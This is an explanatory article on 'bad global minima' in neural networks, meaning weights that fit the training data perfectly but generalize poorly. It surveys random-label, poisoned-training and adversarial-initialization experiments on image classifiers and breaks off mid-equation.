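# Bad global minima: neural networks that fit their training data perfectly and generalize poorly

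## What a bad global minimum is

A bad global minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network classifies every training example correctly but does much worse on new examples than the same kind of network does after ordinary training. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) uses the term for "global minima that generalize poorly". Training accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a network from a good one, since both score 100%. Bad global minima bear on an old puzzle in the theory of deep learning, which is why large networks trained in practice usually do well on new data even though they have enough weights to memorize their training data.

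### Training, testing and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Developers adjust the weights using a set of labelled examples called the training set. They hold back a second set from the same source, the test set, until the end, and a network that does well on it "generalizes". Much of the research on bad minima uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gets 10% of the images right.

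The error of a network is the share of examples it gets wrong. Error is a poor guide for adjusting weights, because a very small change to a weight usually leaves every prediction as it was. Training therefore works on a loss, a smooth measure of how far the scores are from the right answers, averaged over the $N$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i; w),\, y_i)$$

Here $f(x_i; w)$ is the network's output on example $x_i$ with weights $w$, and $y_i$ is the label. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the step $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Liu and colleagues used batches of 128. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

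Practitioners usually add momentum, weight decay or data augmentation to SGD. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, which smooths the path. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an $\ell_2$ penalty). Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as random crops and mirror images, under the same label. Weight decay and augmentation are forms of explicit regularization, which means they are added deliberately to favor simpler solutions. SGD without any of the three is called "vanilla" SGD. Even vanilla SGD has an implicit bias, because the optimizer and its starting point favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

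### Zero training error and zero loss

Strictly, a global minimum is a point where the loss takes its lowest value anywhere. For the squared loss such a point can exist at ordinary, finite weights: the network outputs exactly the target values and the loss is zero. Most classifiers, though, use the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the $K$ classes into probabilities and charges the network for the probability it withheld from the right class $y$:

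$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

The fraction is below 1 for any finite scores, so the loss is always above zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out how this affects training in the simplest case, a linear classifier on two classes that some weight vector $w_*$ separates perfectly. From any starting point, a small move in the direction of $w_*$ lowers the loss on every example. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights, so gradient descent never reaches a minimum. The loss falls towards zero roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the length of the weight vector grows without limit, but only as fast as $\log t$. They saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network (the standard type for images) on CIFAR-10. At epoch 2,000 it had zero training error and a loss of 0.0001.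 By epoch 4,000 the loss had fallen to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights had grown from 25.9 to 27.5, while validation error, measured on held-out images, had barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.9%.

Zero training error is a much weaker condition than near-zero training loss. A ten-class network that gives the right class a probability of 0.11 on every training image and splits the rest evenly has 100% training accuracy, but its loss is about 2.21, hardly better than the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Multiplying all the weights and biases of its last layer by 100 reduces the loss to about 0.0002 without changing its prediction on any input. The same scaling can bring the loss close to zero for any network that gets every training example right, whether or not it generalizes. A low enough loss, however, does guarantee zero training error. A misclassified example has a probability of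 at most one half on its true class, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a total loss below $\ln 2$ therefore rules out any training error. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) uses this threshold to define when a network has fitted its data.

When researchers in this area say a classifier is at a "global minimum", they usually mean that it has 100% training accuracy and a tiny loss, which more training could always reduce further. Liu and colleagues treat perfect accuracy on the true training labels as a global optimum. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, require "the same and small training error" and then call solutions good or bad according to their test accuracy.

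We can define a bad global minimum as a network that makes no errors on its correctly labelled training set, has a training loss close to the lowest possible, and has a test accuracy far below what the same architecture reaches after ordinary training on the same data.

The last part is a comparison, with no agreed cut-off. Wu and colleagues say they do not care about small gaps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for example, they want to distinguish solutions with over 95% test accuracy from solutions close to random guessing, all with 100% training accuracy. The comparison also has to be between networks with the same architecture. A plain network without convolutions may fit CIFAR-10 perfectly and get only about half of the test images right, but if ordinary training produces that result, the poor result comes from the architecture, and the minimum is not bad in the sense used here.

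### Bad local minima are a different problem

At a bad global minimum, the network fits its training data perfectly but generalizes poorly, so the training results look fine. A bad local minimum is a point where the loss is lower than at all neighbouring points but still well above what the network could reach elsewhere. Gradient descent can get stuck there, and anyone who knows how good a fit is possible can then see from the training loss that something went wrong.

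Bad local minima exist. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gave a computer-assisted proof for networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, even when a network of exactly the same form had generated the target values. (A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero.) In their experiments, the chance of landing in such a minimum was high and rose with the size of the network, but adding a few more units than the task required made these minima far rarer. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves more generally that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units and squared loss have a local minimum strictly worse than the global one whenever a linear model cannot fit the data perfectly.

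Later theoretical work has moved towards conditions under which the problem goes away. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) gives conditions under which, for the squared loss, every point with zero gradient outside an exceptional set of zero volume fits all the training samples exactly. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a perfect fit, because it may still approach a point in the exceptional set. The theorem also covers only the training data, so many of these perfect fits could still fail on the test set.

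### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) brought this possibility to wide attention with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks on it. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. They used SGD with momentum 0.9, kept the learning-rate schedule they had used for the true labels, and turned off weight decay and data augmentation.

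Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. The table compares the random-label runs with the true-label runs, both without weight decay or augmentation. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
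|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

These networks have between 24 and 35 weights per training image, so some capacity to memorize is expected. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network needs only slightly more than two weights per example to fit any labels. Ordinary training found the memorizing weights surprisingly easily. The networks also fitted images of random noise. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network trained on random labels for these images, without being tuned to fit them, got 95.20% of the training labels right and 0.11% of the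 test images.

The finding that SGD can fit random labels counts against a natural explanation of why oversized networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this explanation in terms of nominal capacity, which covers everything a network could express under some setting of its weights, and effective capacity, which covers only what the training procedure can reach. If SGD could reach only a small set of simple functions, classical learning theory would predict a small gap between training and test error, however many weights the network had. But SGD should then have failed to fit random labels.

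The networks in the last two columns of the table fit the random labels, so they get most of the true training labels wrong and are not bad global minima for CIFAR-10. They are minima of a different loss, which has no good minimum because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody expects any fit to random labels to generalize. But the experiment does show that the networks have spare capacity, and a network that can fit any labelling should also be able to fit the true labels on the training images while getting other images wrong.

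Zhang and colleagues came close to showing this directly. In further runs, they randomized only some of the labels, each with a fixed probability. The networks again fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. In such a run, the network correctly classifies every image that kept its true label. It therefore fits that smaller training set perfectly, but it probably generalizes worse than the same network trained on those images alone. Confirming this would require training that second network, which they did not report doing.

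Even linear models can have bad global minima. If there are at least as many features as examples, and the examples are linearly independent, the equations $Xw = y$ for a perfect fit have a solution for any labels $y$. With more features than examples, they have infinitely many. Zhang and colleagues note that it is easy to pick one that does not generalize, for instance by also forcing it to match random labels on the test data. SGD that starts from zero does not pick such a solution. Each step adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of the training examples, which contains only one perfect fit, the one with the smallest norm. This is a clear example of implicit bias, but the norm is not a reliable way to tell good fits from bad in general. On MNIST, a preprocessing step that halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, raised the norm of this solution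 from about 220 to 390.

There is no comparably complete account of deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, as classical theorems do for whole classes of models. Soudry and colleagues had remarked that most global minima of an oversized network "will not generalize well", but they said this as background to their proof and did not measure it. Wu and colleagues observed that ordinary training rarely ends in a bad minimum.

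Three questions remain. The first is whether bad global minima exist for true labels in networks of realistic size, and how to build them. The second is whether gradient descent reaches them and stays there, since a minimum matters less if training never reaches it or leaves it at once. The third is what their existence implies for anyone who has only a perfect training score to judge a network by.

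## Fitting the training set while getting other examples wrong

A bad global minimum for true labels is easy to construct in theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target values, some two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights outputs exactly the target value at every point. The points can include both the training images with correct targets and the test images with wrong ones.

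### A network built to fail the test

The network in the proof has the form

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, x \rangle - b_j,\, 0)$$

The network has $2n+d$ parameters: $d$ weights in the vector $a$, $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$. The vector $a$ reduces each input $x_i$ to a single number $z_i = \langle a, x_i \rangle$. Since the inputs all differ, we can choose $a$ so that these numbers all differ too, and then sort the inputs by $z$. We put one threshold just below each number, so that $b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < \dots < b_n < z_n$. Hidden unit $j$ then outputs zero for every input before the $j$-th and a positive value from the $j$-th onwards. So the output at the first input depends only on $w_1$, the output at the second depends only on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights in order, choosing each $w_j$ to fit the $j$-th target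 without changing the outputs at earlier inputs.

Three points are enough to produce a bad minimum this way. Suppose that $z$ is 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the true labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first two points are the training set, and the third is the test set. Fitting the first label requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. Fitting the second requires $1.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. At the third point, the first two units contribute $5 - 9 = -4$, so $w_3 = 10$ gives the correct output, 1, while $w_3 = 8$ gives the wrong output, 0. Both networks have a squared loss of zero on the training set.

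The same construction works for CIFAR-10, where each image consists of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers. The network needs 103,072 weights to fit the 50,000 training images, and $2 \cdot 60{,}000 + 3{,}072 = 123{,}072$ to fit them while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. If we number the classes from 0 to 9 and use the squared loss, the larger network has zero training loss and a test accuracy of 0%, which is worse than guessing. The construction only requires the images to be distinct, because no function can be right on a training image and wrong on an exact copy of it with the same label.

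The theorem's network has a single output, whereas classifiers normally produce one score per class. Giving the same hidden units ten sets of output weights, one for each class, fixes this and brings the total to $11n + d = 663{,}072$ parameters. That is still only a little over half the size of the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels for CIFAR-10. Scaling up the output weights then brings the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as we like.

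These counts are low partly because all the hidden units share the vector $a$. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each unit has its own incoming weights, so a single-output network with 60,000 hidden units would have about 184 million weights. That network can also represent the constructed solution, since we can give every unit the same incoming weights. The much narrower fully connected networks in Zhang's experiments got about half of the test images right. If ordinary training does about as well on the wider network, the constructed solution is also a bad minimum in the comparative sense.

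The theorem proves that such weights exist, but not that training would find them, and the network it constructs looks nothing like what training produces. That network's output depends on only one number computed from the image, and it zigzags as that number grows, with up to 60,000 changes of slope. The same 123,072 weights could also be set to get all 60,000 images right, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a bad solution over a perfect one. The theorem also does not cover the convolutional networks that people use for images. Zhang and colleagues extend it to deeper networks, with $k$ layers of width proportional to $n/k$, but these are also built by hand.

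### Training on a poison set

Researchers use gradient descent to find bad minima in standard networks. They train a network on the real training set together with a poison set, which contains extra examples from the same source that the network is trained to get wrong. If the network has enough capacity to do both, it reaches zero training error on the real data but performs poorly on other examples. The researchers then remove the poison set and evaluate the weights using the original training loss and a separate test set.

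Wu and colleagues call the extra examples an attack set and give each of them a wrong label. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{Wu}}(w) = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{S_{\text{train}}} \ell(f(x; w),\, y) \;+\; \gamma\, \frac{1}{|S_{\text{attack}}|}\sum_{S_{\text{attack}}} \ell(f(x; w),\, y_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the attack set counts. Neither term can be negative, so if training brings the sum below some small value, the ordinary training loss is below that value too.

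Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, use a different second term. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{Huang}}(w) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t} -\log p_w(x, y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p} -\log\left[1 - p_w(x, y)\right]$$

Here $D_t$ is the training set, $D_p$ is the poison set, and $p_w(x,y)$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is a reversed cross-entropy, which approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The poison factor $\beta$ is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set.

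With two classes, the two losses are equivalent. Any probability not given to the true class goes to the other one, so reversing the cross-entropy is the same as flipping the label, and a weight of $\gamma$ corresponds to a poison factor of $\beta = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$. With ten classes, Huang's loss is less demanding, because the network can predict any wrong class and is barely penalized for being unsure. A network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 per attack image under Wu's version with cross-entropy, but only 0.11 per poison image under Huang's.

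Wu and colleagues first illustrate the effect with five points taken from the cubic $y = x^3 - 3x^2 - x + 1$, with a little noise added. Networks of several depths, including a 12-layer network with about 18,000 weights, all fit the points with simple curves when trained without regularization. By adding attack points, Wu and colleagues got a network to fit the same five points with a much more complicated curve, so the networks were not limited to simple ones.

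Their main experiments use images. They trained dozens of copies of the small network, which has 3,781 weights, on the first 512 images of either MNIST or SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers, and used the rest of each training set for the attack. They also trained ResNet-32, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers and about half a million weights, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without regularization or data augmentation, and used the other 40,000 images as the attack set. They varied $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set, and also varied the optimizer for the small networks. The resulting solutions had about 100% training accuracy and a wide range of test accuracies. They show the individual accuracies in scatter plots and describe the worst solutions as close to random guessing.

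Wu and colleagues also plot networks trained normally on the same few images, which are the right benchmark because the training sets are so small. These networks have higher test accuracy than the poisoned ones, although both fit the training set.

Huang and colleagues first trained a small ResNet with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 weights on CIFAR-10. The linear model's inputs were pixel intensities and products of pairs of them. Both models reached 100% training accuracy, but the ResNet got 92% of the test images right and the linear model 49%. The ResNet's higher test accuracy could mean that networks like it have no bad minima, or that they have them only in remote parts of weight space where training never starts. Huang and colleagues used the poisoned loss to test which explanation was right.

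Huang and colleagues report the clearest numbers for SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra images that can serve as the poison set, so the real training set does not have to shrink. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, one normally and one with poison, from the same initial weights and with the same settings apart from the poison factor.

| | Normal training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the real training set | 100% | 100% |
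| Accuracy on the test set | 97.1% | 28.2% |

The poisoned network makes about 25 times as many test errors as the normal one. Both had the same architecture and starting point, so those cannot explain the difference. The experiment is a more direct demonstration than the theorem because the bad minimum belongs to a standard network that is very accurate after normal training.

Later work has mostly used the recipe to study the geometry of these minima. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) repeated it with 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that poisoned minima usually take up less volume in weight space than normal ones. This agrees with what Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report for overfitted networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

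### Random labels instead of wrong ones

The extra labels can be random rather than systematically wrong. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained a version of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, on a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They varied the size of the confusion set. The network fitted both sets with zero error each time, and its error on an independent test set rose as the confusion set grew.

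In Zhang's partly randomized runs, increasing the label noise also left fewer correct labels to learn from. In the confusion-set experiment, all 10,000 correct labels stay in the training set. About a tenth of the random labels are also correct by chance, which if anything adds a little useful information. The rise in test error must therefore come from fitting the bad labels.

The training procedure was otherwise ordinary. Neyshabur and colleagues trained the network using SGD with momentum 0.9, batches of 64 and a fixed learning rate of 0.01 until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. They used no weight decay, but they did use dropout, a form of explicit regularization that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Dropout did not prevent the network from fitting the random labels.

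Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether some property of the weights could distinguish better minima from worse ones without a test set. Their main candidates were norms, which measure the size of the weights. A raw norm would be misleading, because under the cross-entropy loss it keeps growing as training continues. They therefore compared the norm with the margin, which is the score of an example's correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Scaling up the last layer increases both the norm and the margin.

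To keep a few unusual examples from dominating, they used the 5th percentile of the margins over the training set, $\gamma_{\text{margin}}$. Their simplest measure multiplies the squared norms of the weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$ of the network's $D$ layers:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{margin}}^2} \prod_{i=1}^{D} \|W_i\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $i$. Two other measures, the path norms, multiply the weights along each route from an input to an output and sum the results over all routes. One uses the weights' absolute values and the other uses their squares. A fourth measure replaces the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Before measuring anything, the researchers rewrote each network to compute the same function without its batch-normalization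 layers, which rescale the signals between layers.

Among the confusion-set networks, those with larger norms had higher test error. Sharpness, meaning how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum, was a poor guide to test error on its own. One simple explanation for the result on norms is that a network that has learned the patterns shared by images of a class needs few changes to fit another correctly labelled image, but needs extra capacity for each random label because no such pattern lies behind it. Neyshabur and colleagues had also trained the network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either all true or all random labels. The norm measures were always higher for random labels, and the gap widened as they added examples.

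A norm should not replace a test set, because the measures failed in another experiment in the same paper. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST. Test error kept falling as the networks got wider, but two of the norm measures rose beyond 128 hidden units. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* concludes that the measures cannot fully explain the results of these experiments.

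In a later comparison of many networks, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found that many norm-based measures predicted generalization poorly, and that they correlated negatively with it when the optimization procedure added randomness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) calls the work of Neyshabur and colleagues "primarily qualitative". It points to an evaluation of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained models, in which two measures that combine sharpness with a norm had rank correlations with generalization of only 0.360 and 0.398 (1 would be a perfect ranking). A measure that separates a poisoned network, which is an extreme case, from a normal one may still be unable to rank two normal networks whose test accuracies differ by a few points.

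### Bad minima close to a normal training run

A bad minimum might exist but lie so far from the usual starting points that training could never come near it. Huang and colleagues investigated this possibility using the swiss roll, a toy problem in which a network has to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a plane. Random guessing classifies 50% of the points correctly.

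They first trained a network normally with SGD from random weights, saving the weights after every tenth epoch. The final network had perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. They then started the poisoned training from each set of saved weights. Every time, this training reached a nearby minimum with almost perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy below 53%, barely better than guessing. They conclude that "bad minima are everywhere" around the path that SGD takes, but that SGD avoids them.

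Huang and colleagues drew the regions of the plane that networks assigned to each class, at several levels of test accuracy. All the networks had training accuracy above 99.5%. When test accuracy is high, the boundary runs between the two arms of the roll, far from the training points. As test accuracy falls, the region assigned to each class extends into the other class's area, and the boundary gets closer to the training points. In the worst networks, many training points sit on small "islands" of the correct class or at the tips of narrow "peninsulas", so the network classifies them correctly but often misclassifies new points a short distance away.

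The search is good evidence that distance alone does not keep SGD away from bad minima, at least on this problem. Huang and colleagues plot the saved weights and the bad minima in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances, so the plot doesn't show how far apart they are in weight space. Closeness may also be less surprising than it sounds, because a network with many spare weights can probably change its behaviour on new points with a fairly small move in whatever direction the extra examples push it. The swiss roll is also a much simpler problem than CIFAR-10, with two input dimensions and two classes rather than 3,072 dimensions and ten classes. Huang and colleagues trained poisoned networks on SVHN as well, but they describe the search along the training path only for the swiss roll.

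### The information in the poison set

All of these training experiments depend on examples that ordinary training doesn't use. Poisoned training takes images from outside the training set and adds a second gradient to each step that pushes the network towards mistakes on them. In Wu's CIFAR-10 experiment, four times as many images were available for the attack as for training.

Suppose someone added the same 40,000 images with their correct labels instead. The resulting network would also fit the 10,000 training images perfectly, and it would almost certainly do better on the test set than a network trained on those 10,000 alone. The extra labels would explain the better result, just as they explain the poisoned networks' worse one, so neither is evidence that ordinary training on 10,000 images tends to end in an unusually good or bad solution.

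The poor test results may partly come from generalization. When the extra labels are wrong in a consistent way, a network can learn the error and repeat it on similar images in the test set. This is less of a concern for the confusion sets of Neyshabur and colleagues, because random labels have no pattern to learn. The harm there more likely comes from the distortions the network needs to memorize them.

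The poison experiments show that these architectures can fit the training data in ways that do not generalize. The 97.1% and 28.2% networks on SVHN both solve the same training problem, so any explanation of why ordinary training produces the first must also cover why it does not produce the second. The experiments do not measure how often training without poison would end in a bad minimum. Wu and colleagues used the attack set because ordinary training kept giving them good solutions. A stricter test must lead SGD to a bad minimum using only the training images, for example by first training on them with random labels.

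## Training on random labels first, then on true labels

Liu and colleagues led SGD to bad global minima using only the training images. They first trained a network on those images with random labels, then switched to the true labels and continued training with vanilla SGD. The network reached perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy was far below that of the same architecture trained from random weights. They released the work in 2019 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

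They call the weights at the end of the first stage an adversarial initialization. These weights contain no information about the true labels, because the first stage uses only the images. They are also not a minimum for the true labels, since a network that has memorized random labels gets most of the true ones wrong. It makes these wrong predictions confidently, so its loss on the true labels is much higher than that of uniform guessing. SGD therefore has to reduce the loss a lot in the second stage. Unlike in poisoned training, every step of this stage uses only correctly labelled training images.

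### How the experiment works

Liu and colleagues first trained a small ReLU network, with 100 hidden units in each layer, to separate 100 points in a plane, 50 from each of two well-separated Gaussian clouds. When trained on the true labels from random weights, SGD found a boundary with close to the largest possible margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest points on either side). Training on random labels produced an extremely complicated boundary that ran very close to many points. When they switched to the true labels, SGD reached 100% accuracy, but the boundary was still needlessly complicated and had a small margin. They repeated the second stage with weight decay and with extra copies of each point shifted by random noise, and the boundary returned to nearly the largest margin. Two well-separated clouds need only a simple boundary, so the complicated one must come from the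 starting weights.

For real images, they build the adversarial initialization as follows:

1. Make $R$ copies of each training image.
2. In each copy, set a randomly chosen $N$% of the pixels to zero.
3. Give each copy its own label, drawn uniformly at random from all the classes.
4. Train the network on all the copies with vanilla SGD, starting from random weights, until it gets 100% of these labels right. If the architecture cannot manage this, train until it stops improving.

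The resulting weights are the start for training on the original images with their true labels.

Copies of the same image usually get different labels, so the network can only fit those labels by reacting to which pixels are missing. Data augmentation teaches the network to ignore such alterations, which may partly explain why augmentation in the second stage repairs much of the damage.

Liu and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures on each of four datasets. The architectures were VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The datasets were CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes; CINIC-10, which has 90,000 training images and 90,000 test images; and a restricted version of ImageNet with about 123,000 training images. They shrank the ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels to save time,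 which lowered the test accuracy of ordinary training from 96% to 87%. They ran each setup with five random seeds.

The second stage compared vanilla SGD with SGD plus random crops and flips, weight decay and a momentum of 0.9. Both used the same learning rates, which for the CIFAR datasets were 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

### Test accuracy from each start

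Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of augmentation, weight decay and momentum. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent and the gap between the two starting points in percentage points.

| Second-stage training | Random start | Adversarial start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SGD | 84.84 | 56.02 | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.37 | 89.40 | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.35 | 83.17 | 4.2 |
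| Momentum | 89.20 | 89.02 | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.68 | 94.19 | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.45 | 92.76 | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.05 | 88.93 | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.32 | 95.35 | 0.0 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in all sixteen cases. With vanilla SGD, the adversarial start nearly tripled test errors, from about 1,500 to about 4,400 out of 10,000. Both starts used the same architecture, true labels, optimizer and learning rates, so the starting weights must account for the difference. The network with 56% test accuracy is a bad global minimum by any reasonable cut-off, whether compared with vanilla SGD from random weights or with the full recipe.

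Liu and colleagues conclude that each of the three additions lets SGD largely escape the bad start, but that two are needed to make test accuracy independent of the start. Momentum is an exception, because it leaves a gap of only 0.2 points by itself, about the size of the variation they report between runs. With weight decay alone, test accuracy from the adversarial start averaged 83.2%, with a reported variation of 3.7 points, so some runs probably recovered far better than others.

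Closing the gap between the random and adversarial starts is also different from raising accuracy overall. With momentum alone, both starts lead to about 89% accuracy, six points below the full recipe. Augmentation alone leaves a four-point gap, but it reaches higher accuracy from the adversarial start than vanilla SGD does from random weights.

The pattern was similar in the other setups. With vanilla SGD, test accuracy dropped most on CIFAR-100, by up to 40%, and it dropped less for DenseNet-40 than for the other architectures. The full recipe reached nearly the same test accuracy from both starts. The adversarial start did not slow the fitting of the true labels.

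*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that training on random labels can speed up later training. Networks trained first on randomly labelled images learned a separate set of images faster than networks trained from scratch, even after allowing for simple effects such as the size of the weights. Maennel and colleagues attribute the speedup to an alignment between the weights and the main directions of variation in the images, and add that specialization in later layers can hide this benefit. Faster fitting does not guarantee better test accuracy, and their second set contained new images, whereas Liu and colleagues used the same images in both stages.

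### Signs of complexity

Liu and colleagues varied $R$, the number of randomly labelled copies of each image, on CIFAR-10 while zeroing 10% of the pixels in each copy. The test accuracy of vanilla SGD fell as $R$ increased, quickly at first and then more slowly. The test accuracy of the full recipe stayed essentially the same. They did not try much larger values because the time needed to fit the copies grows in proportion to $R$.

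They also compared several rough measures of the final networks' complexity. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, vanilla SGD produced a larger weight norm and larger values of the two path norms from the adversarial start than from random weights. The full recipe produced the smallest norms from either start, but this is weak evidence of lower complexity, since weight decay would shrink the weights in any case.

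The robustness test avoids this problem because it measures how the network's predictions respond to changes in the image. Liu and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. If an image lies close to the decision boundary, this small change is enough to cause an error. On all four datasets, ResNet-50 networks trained with vanilla SGD from the adversarial start were the easiest to fool. This agrees with the small margins in the two-cloud example, but the method takes only one step, so it measures the margin only roughly.

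For the Reproducibility Challenge 2021, Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) rewrote part of the experiment in JAX instead of the original PyTorch. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from both starting points, with vanilla SGD and with the full recipe, using five seeds. Their accuracies were close to the original ones and confirmed the main claim. Training took too much compute for them to test the other three architectures, the other three datasets or the other six rows of the table, so the result for momentum alone comes only from the original runs.

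The norms were harder to reproduce. The path norms did not show the original pattern. The Frobenius norm showed a similar trend, but Coelho and colleagues measured values around $10^5$, whereas the original plot for ResNet-18 shows values around $10^{50}$, possibly because it shows the product of all the layers' norms, which can easily become that large. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the norms are weak evidence about these networks.

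Coelho and colleagues also noticed that the released code sets one randomly chosen colour channel of each selected pixel to zero, which leaves red, green or blue specks, whereas the published algorithm blanks out the whole pixel. With $N = 10$, the code sets about 102 of an image's 3,072 numbers to zero, instead of about 307. They kept this behaviour in their version, so neither set of results tests the published algorithm. The main claim does not depend on this detail, since it requires only some starting point built from randomly labelled images.

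*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), by a different group, used the same two-stage recipe to create a starting point for its study of SGD with noisy labels. The resulting ResNet-18 had zero training loss and 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### An earlier experiment with a smaller drop

The idea of training on wrong labels first predates 2019. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) used it in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* to make networks with the same training performance differ on the test set. They credit Xavier Boix with the suggestion.

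In one experiment, a five-layer convolutional network with about 189,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with some of the labels randomly swapped among the images. It then trained on the correct labels for 80 epochs, without data augmentation. The more labels were swapped in the first stage, the worse the network did on the test set, although it always ended with zero training error. The same happened on CIFAR-100.

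Liu and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one Liao and colleagues used in 2018, and the drop in the 2018 experiment as less dramatic. The first stage in Liu and colleagues' method is much harsher. It randomizes all the labels, uses several copies of each image with conflicting labels, and continues until the network has fitted everything, whereas Liao and colleagues stopped after 30 epochs. The 2018 experiment has the advantage of controlling for training loss. For each network, Liao and colleagues chose the saved weights whose training loss was closest to 0.006, so differences in training progress cannot explain the results.

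They went on to ask whether the training set itself contains a sign of the difference. In a ReLU network without biases beyond the first layer, dividing a layer's weights by their norm rescales the output but does not change any prediction. We can therefore write the network as

$$f(W; x) = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_K \, f(\tilde{W}; x)$$

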